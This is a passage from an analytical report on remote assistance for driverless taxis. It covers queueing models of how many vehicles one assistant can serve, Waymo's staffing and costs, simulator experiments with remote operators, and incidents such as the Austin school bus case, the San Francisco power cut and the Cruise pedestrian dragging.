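Motional's figures are shares of all interactions, so we can't tell from them whether the total fell. For example, 100 interactions over a given distance in 2022 would include 90 involving static obstacles and 10 others. If those others are still as common but now make up 94 per cent of interactions, the total over the same distance has fallen by 89 per cent to about 10.6, and fewer than one involves a static obstacle. But if the total is still 100, interactions involving static obstacles have fallen to 6 and all others have risen from 10 to 94.

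They are still good evidence that something changed with static obstacles. Requests about static obstacles must have become rarer per mile unless the total request rate rose at least 15-fold, which is hard to believe. Motional's explanation is also plausible, because a car that can't change lanes around a parked lorry needs help however well engineers tune its trigger. But part of the change could have come from relaxing a rule, if the cars could already plan such lane changes in 2022 but needed a person to approve them. Motional's cars might also have been driving on different streets.

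Waymo's evidence is broader and vaguer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said that continuous improvements in the ADS had "materially reduced" the rate of requests per mile and that it expected the improvement to continue, but it gave no rate for any year. In 2023, Waymo wrote that its cars now resolved without assistance the vast majority of events in which they stopped "or would have come to a stop in the past". That claim combines stops that still happen with stops that no longer do, so it can't be used to measure a trend.

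Waymo also argues in the letter that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well the ADS performs. The asking rule mostly supports this. But if the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, a fall in that number is weak evidence of better driving. As at Cruise, a change to the trigger alone could lower it. If Waymo's cars resolve 80 out of 100 requests before anyone answers, and each takes a few seconds, making the cars wait slightly longer before asking could remove up to 80 per cent of requests, but cars that needed help would get it later.

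Dark traffic lights are the best public example of staff setting the rules for when a vehicle asks for help. After the December 2025 power cut, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and was now refining them to suit a larger fleet. Its cars could already treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its 2023 post had listed broken traffic lights at major San Francisco junctions among the problems it had learned from. Many of the requests during the power cut were therefore probably due to an old precaution rather than an inability to cross.

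Waymo's update also gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so a car has better grounds for concluding that a signal is dead. That could lower p as well as relax the rule. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the old rule contributed to the trouble, because a Waymo representative questioned by officials cited trade secrets and would not say how many cars had stalled (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

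To separate the causes, a company would have to hold the situations constant. Waymo did this on a small scale in 2023, after very heavy fog caused trouble for its cars in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace. Engineers tested the same scenario with newer software and found that the car could drive through that level of fog. A company could test remote assistance in a similar way by running a few thousand old requests through its current software. Engineers would count how often the car still asked for help and, when it didn't, check whether it acted correctly. They could then restore the old trigger and the old rules one at a time to see how much of the fall in requests each explained. None of the seven companies gave Markey such a result.

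## How many vehicles one assistant can serve

The number of vehicles that one remote assistant can serve depends mainly on how often each vehicle requests help and how long each request takes. Timing also matters, because ten requests spread over an hour are much easier to handle than ten that arrive together.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that has to reach a target in a field of trees and rocks. A person gives it a direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits.

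The robot's neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the person needs to get it going again. One robot therefore takes up IE/(IE + NT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

If a robotaxi drives for 29 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, an assistant can serve 30 vehicles. Either doubling the driving time to 58 minutes or halving the handling time to 30 seconds raises the figure to 59. Better tools for assistants can therefore increase the number of vehicles each one serves as much as better driving can.

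Olsen and Goodrich add several warnings. A slower robot needs attention less often but may get less done. A more capable robot may need more complicated instructions, which can cancel the gain. Interaction effort also rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. People who don't trust a robot step in sooner, which makes it look less autonomous than it is.

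Assistants put much of their effort into understanding the situation. In *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, Scholtz estimated the time this takes separately from the time the intervention takes. An assistant who needs 20 seconds to understand a scene and two seconds to click an answer has a handling time of 22 seconds.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood developed the formula further and described how to measure its parts. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. They expected this number to depend heavily on the task, so it is weak evidence about robotaxis.

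The formula also allows no idle time. An assistant with 30 vehicles in the example would be busy every minute of the shift, and each request would have to arrive just as the assistant finished the previous one. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some vehicles would wait while the assistant helped others.

### A shared pool as a queue

Waymo sends each request to whichever qualified assistant is free. Call centres work similarly, and the mathematics they use for staffing applies here.

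Let λ be the number of requests per minute and h the average handling time in minutes. Their product, A = λh, is the offered load, which is the average number of assistants that the requests would keep busy. If there are N assistants and N is greater than A, the Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait:

P(wait) = T / (S + T)

where

T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1) / (N−1)!

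The average wait, counting requests that don't wait, is P(wait) × h / (N − A). The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that no vehicle leaves the queue. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) points out that the exponential distribution is unrealistic because it includes many handling times close to zero, which are rare in practice.

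The table applies the formula to 70 assistants and requests that take one minute on average.

| Requests per minute | Share of time assistants are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 50% | About 1 in 8 million | 2 seconds |
| 56 | 80% | 5% | 4 seconds |
| 63 | 90% | 29% | 9 seconds |
| 68 | 97% | 74% | 30 seconds |
| 105 | 100% | Nearly all, once the queue forms | Keeps growing |

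At 35 requests a minute, half the assistants are free on average, so almost no vehicle waits. If requests triple to 105 a minute, the assistants can finish only 70 a minute, so the backlog grows by about 35 a minute. After ten minutes, about 350 vehicles are waiting, and a new request will take about five minutes to reach an assistant. If the rate then returns to normal, the assistants need another ten minutes to clear the backlog.

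A real backlog might grow more slowly, because Waymo's cars often solve the problem while they wait. It might also grow faster if waiting cars block others, which then send their own requests.

Requests wait much less when many assistants share one queue. A lone assistant who is busy half the time would leave half of all requests waiting, and the average wait across all requests would be one minute. Seventy assistants who are equally busy but share a queue would leave almost none waiting, because independent requests that occupy 35 assistants on average are very unlikely to occupy all 70 at once.

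Larger pools also need proportionally less spare capacity. If at most 5 per cent of requests may wait, a load of 5.6 needs 11 assistants, who are busy about half the time. A load of 56 needs 70, who are busy 80 per cent of the time, and a load of 560 needs about 600, who are busy 93 per cent of the time. This supports Kyle Vogt's expectation that a bigger fleet would need fewer assistants per car, even if the cars did not improve.

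The acceptable wait depends on the task. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* considers remote supervisors who watch automated cars merge onto a road. A merge can't wait for a supervisor to become free, so there must nearly always be enough of them. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) calculates two staffing levels for such merges, one that covers the highest number of simultaneous events in a day and one that is the smallest staff that keeps the chance of a shortage below a chosen limit. A robotaxi that has stopped safely can wait in a short queue, so its operator can run its pool of assistants closer to capacity.

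### When one cause stops many cars

Pooling works because independent requests rarely bunch up. If a power cut or a flooded road affects hundreds of cars at once, their requests are no longer independent, and a larger fleet may produce a larger surge. The San Francisco power cut in December 2025 was an example.

Suppose a third of a 3,000-car fleet requests help in the same minute. If each request takes one minute, 70 assistants would need about 14 minutes to answer all 1,000, even if no others arrived. If each takes five minutes, they would need over an hour. To finish the one-minute requests within two minutes, the company would need 500 assistants on duty.

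*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a different kind of bunching, in which one vehicle's request creates a batch of jobs that arrive together. A vehicle that expects trouble sends its current state to the operations centre. Software simulates several ways the scene could develop, and different people choose a path for each version. The vehicle can then use the path chosen for the version closest to what happens. Larger batches cover more possibilities, or let several people check the same one, but they create larger jumps in demand.

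Daw and colleagues analyse what happens when the size of request batches and the number of staff grow in proportion. The queue jumps when a batch arrives, then shrinks until the next one. Making the system larger doesn't smooth out these jumps, though it does smooth out fluctuations when requests arrive independently.

If requests in the earlier example arrive in groups of 20 instead of independently, the average load is still 35, but the number in progress typically varies by about 19 either side of the average, rather than about 6. A pool of 70 that almost never filled up would now be full roughly 5 per cent of the time.

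*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could handle normal demand if every vehicle in the United States were automated. That would be far too few if 147,000 vehicles needed a remote driver at the same moment. At five minutes per vehicle, the queue would take about 39 minutes to clear, even with all the operators on duty.

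The estimate for normal demand is probably far too low. It assumes one five-minute intervention for every 397 hours of driving, which was the disengagement rate in Waymo's Californian testing in 2018, but disengagements are not requests for remote assistance. Vogt's figure of remote assistance for 2 to 4 per cent of driving time implies roughly 100 to 200 times as much help per hour. The comparison between normal demand and a surge is still useful, because normal demand is a poor guide to how many people an emergency would require.

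### What Waymo's staffing figures imply

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty.

Many of those vehicles would have been parked or charging. If cars in service averaged 12 mph, the speed assumed earlier for Cruise, about 2,000 were in service at a typical moment. On that assumption, each assistant covered about 28 cars in service, compared with the 15 to 20 that Cruise reported in 2023.

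Neither ratio measures how often the cars received help. The number of answered requests also depends on how long each one took and how much of the shift the assistants spent waiting for work. The table gives some combinations compatible with 340 miles per assistant-hour.

| Time per request | Share of time busy | Requests per assistant per hour | Miles per answered request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 60 | 6 |
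| 60 seconds | 50% | 30 | 11 |
| 60 seconds | 20% | 12 | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 2.4 | 140 |

The same staffing could therefore mean that vehicles get help every 11 miles or every 140 miles. Waymo says that interactions typically last seconds, which makes the last row unlikely as an average. However, some of its assistants also deal with collisions and the police, which can take much longer.

The cars could send several times as many requests as the assistants answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers. If that means four out of five, and the cars receive an answer every 11 miles, they send a request about every 2 miles. The requests that the cars resolve themselves may still take up assistants' time if somebody has already started looking at the scene.

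The staffing figures set an upper limit on how much help assistants could have given. One assistant-hour for every 340 miles is 10.6 seconds of assistant time per mile. At 12 mph, a mile takes five minutes, so assistants could have been helping for at most 3.5 per cent of driving time if each dealt with one car at a time and never took a break. The real share must be lower, because a pool that busy would have very long queues. Waymo's assistants could not have been steering the fleet remotely, unless the company's staffing figures are badly wrong.

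Waymo's count of remote assistance stops in California was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 204 miles. At February's staffing, each assistant would have handled about 1.7 such stops an hour. Even at five minutes each, these would have filled only 14 per cent of a shift. Waymo may keep a lot of spare capacity, or most requests may come from cars that keep moving or have stopped for a reason the count excludes. The staffing and stop figures also come from different periods, and Waymo's other cities may not resemble California.

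The average of 70 also doesn't show changes over the day. Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and gave examples of overlapping shifts: 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. If the fleet drove twice its average distance in a busy evening hour and the number of assistants stayed the same, each would cover 680 miles.

Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, although the letter gives the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet, which are enough to calculate an average. Waymo may be referring to the ratios in its internal staffing rules. Those would be more informative than the average, particularly if they set a minimum for busy hours.

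### Experiments with remote operators

The queueing model treats handling time as an input and doesn't account for whether the assistants' answers are right. Researchers have used simulators to study how quickly people respond and what happens when they have too much to do. Three recent experiments cover different parts of the job.

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml) tested remote assistance at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) gave people up to four requests at once. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) tested only monitoring, in which people watched several vehicles and decided when another operator should step in. The table also uses figures from *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), Coventry University's account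 of the monitoring experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Vehicles at once | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick and colleagues | 18 people aged 19 to 35 | Classify an obstacle or mark a way past it | 1 | 28 to 36 seconds per request |
| Colley and colleagues | 23 people aged 18 to 28 | Guide cars through roadworks | 1 to 4 | Limit of 120 seconds for all requests |
| Coventry University | 24 experienced drivers, with little monitoring experience | Spot cars that may need help | 3 to 9 | 13 seconds on average to respond |

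#### One request at a time

The participants in Karlsruhe watched recordings from six real driving scenes and answered on a touchscreen. When they only had to say whether an obstacle was static, dynamic or not really there, they took 28 seconds on average. Drawing a path took 34 seconds and marking waypoints took 36, but the differences were not statistically significant. These times are similar to the average session of 27 to 54 seconds estimated earlier for Cruise.

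Participants became faster as they went along. This may have been partly because their skills improved, but each person saw the same six scenes three times, so they may also have remembered the answers. Scenes with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians or cyclists, tended to take longer at first.

On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 1 to 21, average scores ranged from 5.0 for classifying the obstacle to 6.9 for drawing a path. The next request arrived three to eight seconds after each answer, so people were busy about 85 per cent of the time. But each block had only six requests and lasted about four minutes, and the same work may feel heavier after four hours.

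All 18 participants gave the front camera view the highest possible score for relevance, while the map scored 1.7 out of 7. Remote assistants may therefore need less information on their screens than designers tend to provide, at least for simple obstacles. The researchers measured speed, workload and where participants looked, but not how often their answers were wrong.

#### Several requests at once

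Colley and colleagues simulated cars approaching roadworks at about 120 km/h. Each car already had a path for the next 200 metres and needed a person to guide it for another 400. In some trials the person chose from paths the car suggested, while in others they placed waypoints or drew a path with a mouse. The car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions.

People missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw paths. A missed request here is one that the person did not resolve within the time limit, whereas earlier the term meant that a vehicle failed to ask. The average workload score on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. Choosing from suggested paths was clearly the easiest method, and stopped cars spent the least time waiting for instructions with it.

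When several requests were open, participants spent just over 60 per cent of their viewing time on the main screen and about 30 per cent on the smaller one, which showed a second car. Viewing time is a rough measure of divided attention and doesn't show how well participants understood either scene.

The paper concludes that one to three simultaneous requests may be a reasonable range and that people were most satisfied with two. The satisfaction claim is doubtful. Lower scores are better on the paper's scale, and the average score was −0.86 for one request and 0.47 for two, which suggests that people were less satisfied with two requests than with one.

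An assistant limited to three requests at once can serve more than three vehicles. If each car needs help for one minute every half hour, an assistant with 30 cars would have one request open on average. Waymo's shared pool avoids most cases where one assistant has several requests open at once.

Suggested paths may work less well on real roads than they did in the simulation, where at least one of the paths offered was always suitable. A real car may offer only bad ones, and the experiment didn't test whether an assistant used to approving good suggestions would notice.

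#### Watching for trouble

In the Coventry experiment, participants watched simulated cars drive through a suburban setting and decided whether a standby driver should take over. Their awareness of the scene was best with five cars, and they monitored most effectively with five to seven. With only three cars, and so a lower workload, they tended to hand over control unnecessarily.

According to the paper's abstract, people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant drop in performance, but Coventry University reports that performance fell considerably with nine. The two accounts may refer to different measures. The university describes five as the safe number, which is the more cautious reading.

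The average response time of 13 seconds is too long to prevent most crashes. A car at 30 mph covers about 174 metres in that time. A person watching five cars might notice that one is stuck or behaving strangely, but could not reliably stop it from hitting someone who steps into the road.

These limits matter for services in which people continuously monitor the vehicles, as Serve and Coco describe. They don't apply directly to Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant, because Waymo's assistants don't watch cars that haven't sent a request.

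#### Delay and awareness

Colley and colleagues deliberately left out network delay. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), a simulator experiment on remote operation with delay, judged its participants' performance "good enough" but concluded that remote operation still needed study in real use. These experiments don't compare how delay affects advice with how it affects steering.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tests awareness more directly. Up to three vehicles or drones approach the participant's own from different directions, and the participant reports how many there were, where they came from and in what order. The experiment compares pictures, vibration signals and a combination of the two. Because participants can take as long as they like, the experiment tests their understanding of a scene without the time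 pressure of a waiting rider.

### How far the experiments apply to trained staff

Commercial assistants differ from the people in these experiments in ways that affect the results in opposite directions. They have much more practice, and a Waymo assistant handles only the types of request they are certified for, so they should be faster than a student who learned the controls a few minutes earlier. Many real requests are also simpler than planning a route through roadworks. For example, checking whether a car is empty could take two seconds.

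But real assistants work long shifts, and the scenes they see don't repeat in groups of six. An assistant may confirm dozens of harmless requests before getting one where a careless "yes" could hurt somebody. None of the three experiments lasted long enough to test the effect of that boredom. The sessions in *Introducing ROADS* averaged 80 minutes, including training and questionnaires, while Aurora's shifts last 12 hours.

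The comparisons probably apply to commercial fleets better than the absolute numbers do. Trained assistants will most likely also find it easier to choose a path than to draw one, and their work will probably get worse when several cars need attention at once. There is much less reason to think that 28 seconds is the right handling time for a commercial fleet, or that every company should assign five vehicles to each person monitoring them.

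The largest gap in the data is the error rate for short questions, which is q in the previous section's asking rule, the chance of a mistake after advice. An experiment could measure it by showing trained assistants several thousand recorded requests, including rare ones with stopped school buses or people directing traffic, and comparing their answers with those from a careful review. Waymo already grades assistants on correctness as well as handling time, so it may have much of the necessary data. Without q, outsiders could not tell whether answers had become worse when a company increased the number of vehicles per assistant and recorded shorter handling times.

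### What remote staff cost

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per ride. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. At $18 an hour, the wage used earlier for an Uber driver, remote assistance costs about 53 cents a ride. At $30 an hour, which might be closer to the full cost of an American employee, it costs about 88 cents. The true figure may be lower because about half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

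Waymo's cars drive about 10 miles per ride, including the distance without passengers. At 12 mph this takes 50 minutes, and a driver paid $18 an hour would cost $15. On these assumptions, assistants cost less than 4 per cent as much as drivers would.

The saving would disappear if each car needed a remote driver. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than vehicles. The service can share drivers among cars because some cars are idle, but each moving car needs its own driver. With 2,000 cars on the road, Waymo would need about 2,000 remote drivers on duty instead of 70 assistants.

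Remote assistants are only part of the workforce, however. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, describes two studies by Leah Kaplan and colleagues of the work that people still do. In a 2026 paper in *Systems Engineering*, Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and John Paul Helveston used occupation data, observations and interviews to trace what happens to a taxi driver's tasks when taxis become driverless. Some tasks are divided among several jobs, others are combined into a new or larger job, and the automated system also creates new work. The paper doesn't estimate how many people a fleet needs.

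Models in a 2024 *Transport Policy* paper by Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and Helveston suggest that replacing conventional taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 per cent, according to Salvador. That would leave 24 to 43 of every 100 jobs. Waymo had only three or four remote assistants for every 100 cars on the road, so most of the remaining jobs would presumably be in cleaning, maintenance and field support. The estimate depends on the staffing ratios that the researchers assumed, which may change as fleets grow.

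In the model, labour was still a significant cost, but how intensively the company used its vehicles mattered more. A car sitting in a depot earns nothing, while much of its cost continues. Assistants are also paid while they wait for requests. If Waymo had kept 70 assistants on duty but given half as many rides, its assistance cost at $18 an hour would have been $1.06 a ride instead of 53 cents.

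Cost is a larger obstacle when a company staffs for surges. Keeping 210 assistants on duty at all times, enough to handle triple the requests in the earlier example, would add $1.06 to every ride. Keeping the 500 needed to answer 1,000 cars within two minutes would add about $3.25. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep a smaller staff and, when demand jumps, call in extra people, change the rules for when the software asks for help, or take cars out of service. If those measures come too late, much of the harm falls on riders and on the drivers stuck behind the waiting cars.

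## Incidents in which remote assistance failed or was overloaded

Only a few public accounts of incidents are detailed enough to trace a request from the vehicle to a person and back. The fullest record comes from Austin, Texas, where a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer about a school bus. In San Francisco, a power cut produced requests faster than Waymo's staff could answer them. Two years earlier in the same city, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian without waiting for its remote staff.

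### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and nothing dividing them, so oncoming traffic had to stop too. According to NTSB's preliminary account, which draws on video, an empty Waymo car was the first eastbound vehicle to stop.

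The car's software had evidently identified the right possibility, since it sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. NTSB does not report the software's confidence level or which part of the query was uncertain.

After the Waymo stopped, three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it, and another passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. The remote assistant, in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The Waymo had been obeying the law by staying stopped, and it moved only after the assistant replied. A human driver in its place might also have gone, since six vehicles passed the bus in all.

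The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave this answer. It was a clear day, so poor visibility is unlikely to be the reason. The passing cars may have briefly hidden the lights and stop arms, or made it look as if traffic was free to go. The question may also have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. If yes and no were the only choices, an assistant who recognised the bus but couldn't see its lights had no way to report that.

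In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the cause may not be settled until 2027 or 2028.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

The Austin assistant gave the car information about the scene, and the car planned its own path on the assumption that the information was true. The companies' assurance that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice is easier to believe when the advice is a proposed path than when it is information of this kind.

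A collision check compares the planned path with the objects around the car and their likely movements. If no child was in or near the Waymo's lane, the path past the bus would have passed this check. It might have passed even with children waiting on the far pavement, unless the software predicted that one of them would run across. The law requires traffic to stop for a school bus because drivers can't reliably predict whether a child will run across.

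A check against traffic rules would have done no better. The rule requires stopping only for a school bus with active signals, and the assistant had just wrongly told the software that this was not one.

To catch the mistake, the software would have had to compare the answer with its own evidence. Suppose that the car's cameras put the chance of an active school bus at 90 per cent, and that assistants get this kind of question wrong 2 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. Out of 1,000 such scenes:

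- 900 contain an active school bus, and assistants wrongly say "No" in 18 of them
- 100 do not, and assistants correctly say "No" in 98 of them

Of the 116 "No" answers, 18 (about 16 per cent) are wrong. A car that combined the assistant's answer with its own estimate would still calculate roughly a one-in-six chance of an active school bus and should stay where it is, whereas a car that replaced its estimate with the answer would go. If the estimate from the cameras had been only 50 per cent, the same calculation would leave a 2 per cent chance that "No" was wrong, which is still an uncomfortable risk when the error might kill a child.

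These numbers are invented, and NTSB does not say how Waymo's software weighed the answer. But the calculation shows why the vehicle's ability to reject bad advice differs between facts and paths. The software can check a path against objects it detects with confidence, but it usually asks about a fact because its own evidence is weak.

A company could also have the car accept a "Yes" from one assistant but require two to agree on a "No", because a wrong "No" could lead to a death while a wrong "Yes" causes a delay. If each assistant was wrong 2 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 questions. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because two people looking at the same blocked camera view are likely to make the same mistake. The extra work would be limited to the few kinds of question where a wrong answer is this dangerous.

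### The software recall and the later school bus cases

Waymo's cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin for months before remote assistance gave the wrong answer. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 cases between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall in December 2025. Waymo attributed the problem to software that made cars slow or stop for a bus and then proceed. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it solved the problem, but Waymo refused.

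The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo finished updating them on 17 November, eight weeks before the car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus on 12 January. Two days later, another Waymo incident involved a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one more on 25 March. NTSB describes a remote assistant's answer only in the 12 January case.

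On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the fix from an earlier recall was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as stating that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

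Remote assistance may have caused some of these incidents. An update that makes the software better at staying stopped for a school bus won't help if a remote assistant wrongly says there is no bus and the software accepts that answer. NHTSA would need Waymo's assistance logs to find out how often this happened. If it happened only on 12 January, the software caused nearly all the violations, and better-trained assistants would have prevented very few of them.

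The recall also makes the Austin case harder to interpret, because the old fault caused cars to stop for a bus and then drive on. If the update had not fully removed the fault, the Waymo on East Oltorf Street might eventually have passed the bus even without an answer from remote assistance. The sequence on the video suggests that the car drove on because of the answer, but only the car's logs or a simulation could establish what it would have done without one.

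### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

A photo caption in the same article describes one car as unable to detect traffic lights. Waymo says its cars recognised the dark signals and were delayed by the backlog of confirmation requests described earlier. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which supports Waymo's account, because they probably couldn't have done so without recognising them. Some of the stopped cars were stuck behind others, so not all of them were necessarily waiting for an answer.

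If each of those 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute confirmation from an assistant, about 70 assistants (the number Waymo reported two months later) could have handled them all in 100 minutes. A serious backlog therefore suggests that the requests came very close together, that each took much longer than a minute, or that many came from stuck cars whose crossings are not in the total. The assistants also had to serve Waymo's other cities.

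Waymo wrote that its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller power cuts. The queueing calculation in the previous section suggests that the same procedure can fail in a larger power cut even if each car performs as well as before.

The late answers created more work because some waiting cars blocked other Waymos. Stanford CIS suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Telling the third car in a line to proceed doesn't help while the first is still waiting, and assistants who answer requests in the order they arrive may not reach the car at the front first.

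When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Here, staff made one decision for the whole fleet instead of answering each car separately.

For a similar reason, Waymo now gives its cars information about regional power cuts. Many cars had in effect been sending separate requests to confirm the same outage, which needed to be confirmed only once. Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and coordinate more closely with the mayor's office.

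When many cars share one answer that is wrong or out of date, they can all make the same mistake. For example, power may return to some streets while the fleet's information still shows an outage there. The cars would then need to give priority to their own sensor data, which brings back the problem of weighing that data against information from a person or company.

Nearly everything known about the requests comes from Waymo. Its account gives the number of successful crossings but not the number of requests, the longest wait or the number of cars that blocked traffic. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's changes would be enough in a similar power cut with a larger fleet.

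### What Cruise's remote staff saw in October 2023

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona who responded to requests. They did not watch the cars continuously and could not steer them. Two firms that Cruise hired reconstructed what happened on the night of 2 October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) submitted both reports to California's utilities regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

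A human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked too late and ran her over. The car's software detected a collision but wrongly located her at the car's side instead of in front of it. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact and to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not recognize its position as a place to stop.

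The table follows the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which was compiled from the two reports. The table's later times come from Quinn Emanuel.

| Time after impact | The car | The remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | Stops with the woman underneath | Not yet connected |
| 1.83 seconds | Begins to pull over, dragging her | Not yet connected |
| Within 5 seconds | Still moving | Connect to live video and sound |
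| 5.8 seconds | Detects a wheel problem and begins to stop | Connected |
| 8.8 seconds | Stops for good after about 20 feet | Connected |
| About 3 minutes | Sends a 14-second video that leaves out the dragging | Have already received a 3-second video of the impact |
| About 8 minutes | Standing still | Begin speaking to emergency crews through the car |

The car requested help, but it moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. If staff connected at the five-second mark, they had less than a second before the car began to stop by itself because its wheels were slipping against the woman's body. No assistant could have understood the scene and responded in that time.

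Cruise has explained the remote staff's role in conflicting ways. The morning after the crash, a Cruise manager proposed telling NHTSA that Remote Assistance had classed it as a minor collision, for which pulling over was the permitted response. That classification cannot have caused the manoeuvre, because the car started to pull over before anyone had connected to it. Exponent attributes the manoeuvre to the software's mistake about where the woman was.

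Cruise's accounts also differed on when the remote staff connected to the car. In a message quoted by the blogger Luu, Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved before the staff connected. On 16 October the company told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the staff were connected when the car moved. The staff connected while the car was dragging the woman, so each statement is true of part of the manoeuvre. Cruise also told the DMV that the staff gave their first input after the final stop.

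#### What the staff knew and whom they told

According to an interviewer's notes from Cruise's internal review, one remote assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The notes don't quite establish this, because an assistant could have seen the car pull over without realising somebody was under it.

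Quinn Emanuel could not determine what the remote team saw. It learned of the two assistants only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December 2023. One then declined an interview and the other did not respond. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation had reconstructed nearly every other detail.

The remote staff knew that the car had hit a pedestrian, but Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, finds no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. The crews that arrived used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car from moving while they freed the pedestrian.

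Cruise's headquarters first classed the crash as minor, apparently because of a breakdown in communication with its contractors in Arizona and San Francisco, and took two hours to correct this. More than six hours after the crash, an engineer looked at data from the remote assistance centre and worked out that the car had moved one or two lengths with the woman underneath. Cruise had had this evidence since the first minute. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that anyone at Cruise had interviewed the assistants before the internal review, which began eight days after the crash. By then, Cruise had briefed its regulators (see the next section).

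Both investigating firms worked for Cruise, and Exponent relied on data the company supplied. Stanford CIS also points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors, and that the firm's report leaves out General Motors' internal discussions. These are good reasons to be cautious about the report's judgements of people's motives. They matter less for its account of the remote staff's role in the crash, because the timings come from the car's records and many of the findings embarrass Cruise.

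#### Whether the car should have waited

Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a pedestrian should not move again without an override from its remote staff. The timeline strongly supports this proposal. The staff were watching within five seconds, and the video they received showed a person on the bonnet. If the software had required their approval, the car would probably have stayed where it first stopped and not dragged the woman.

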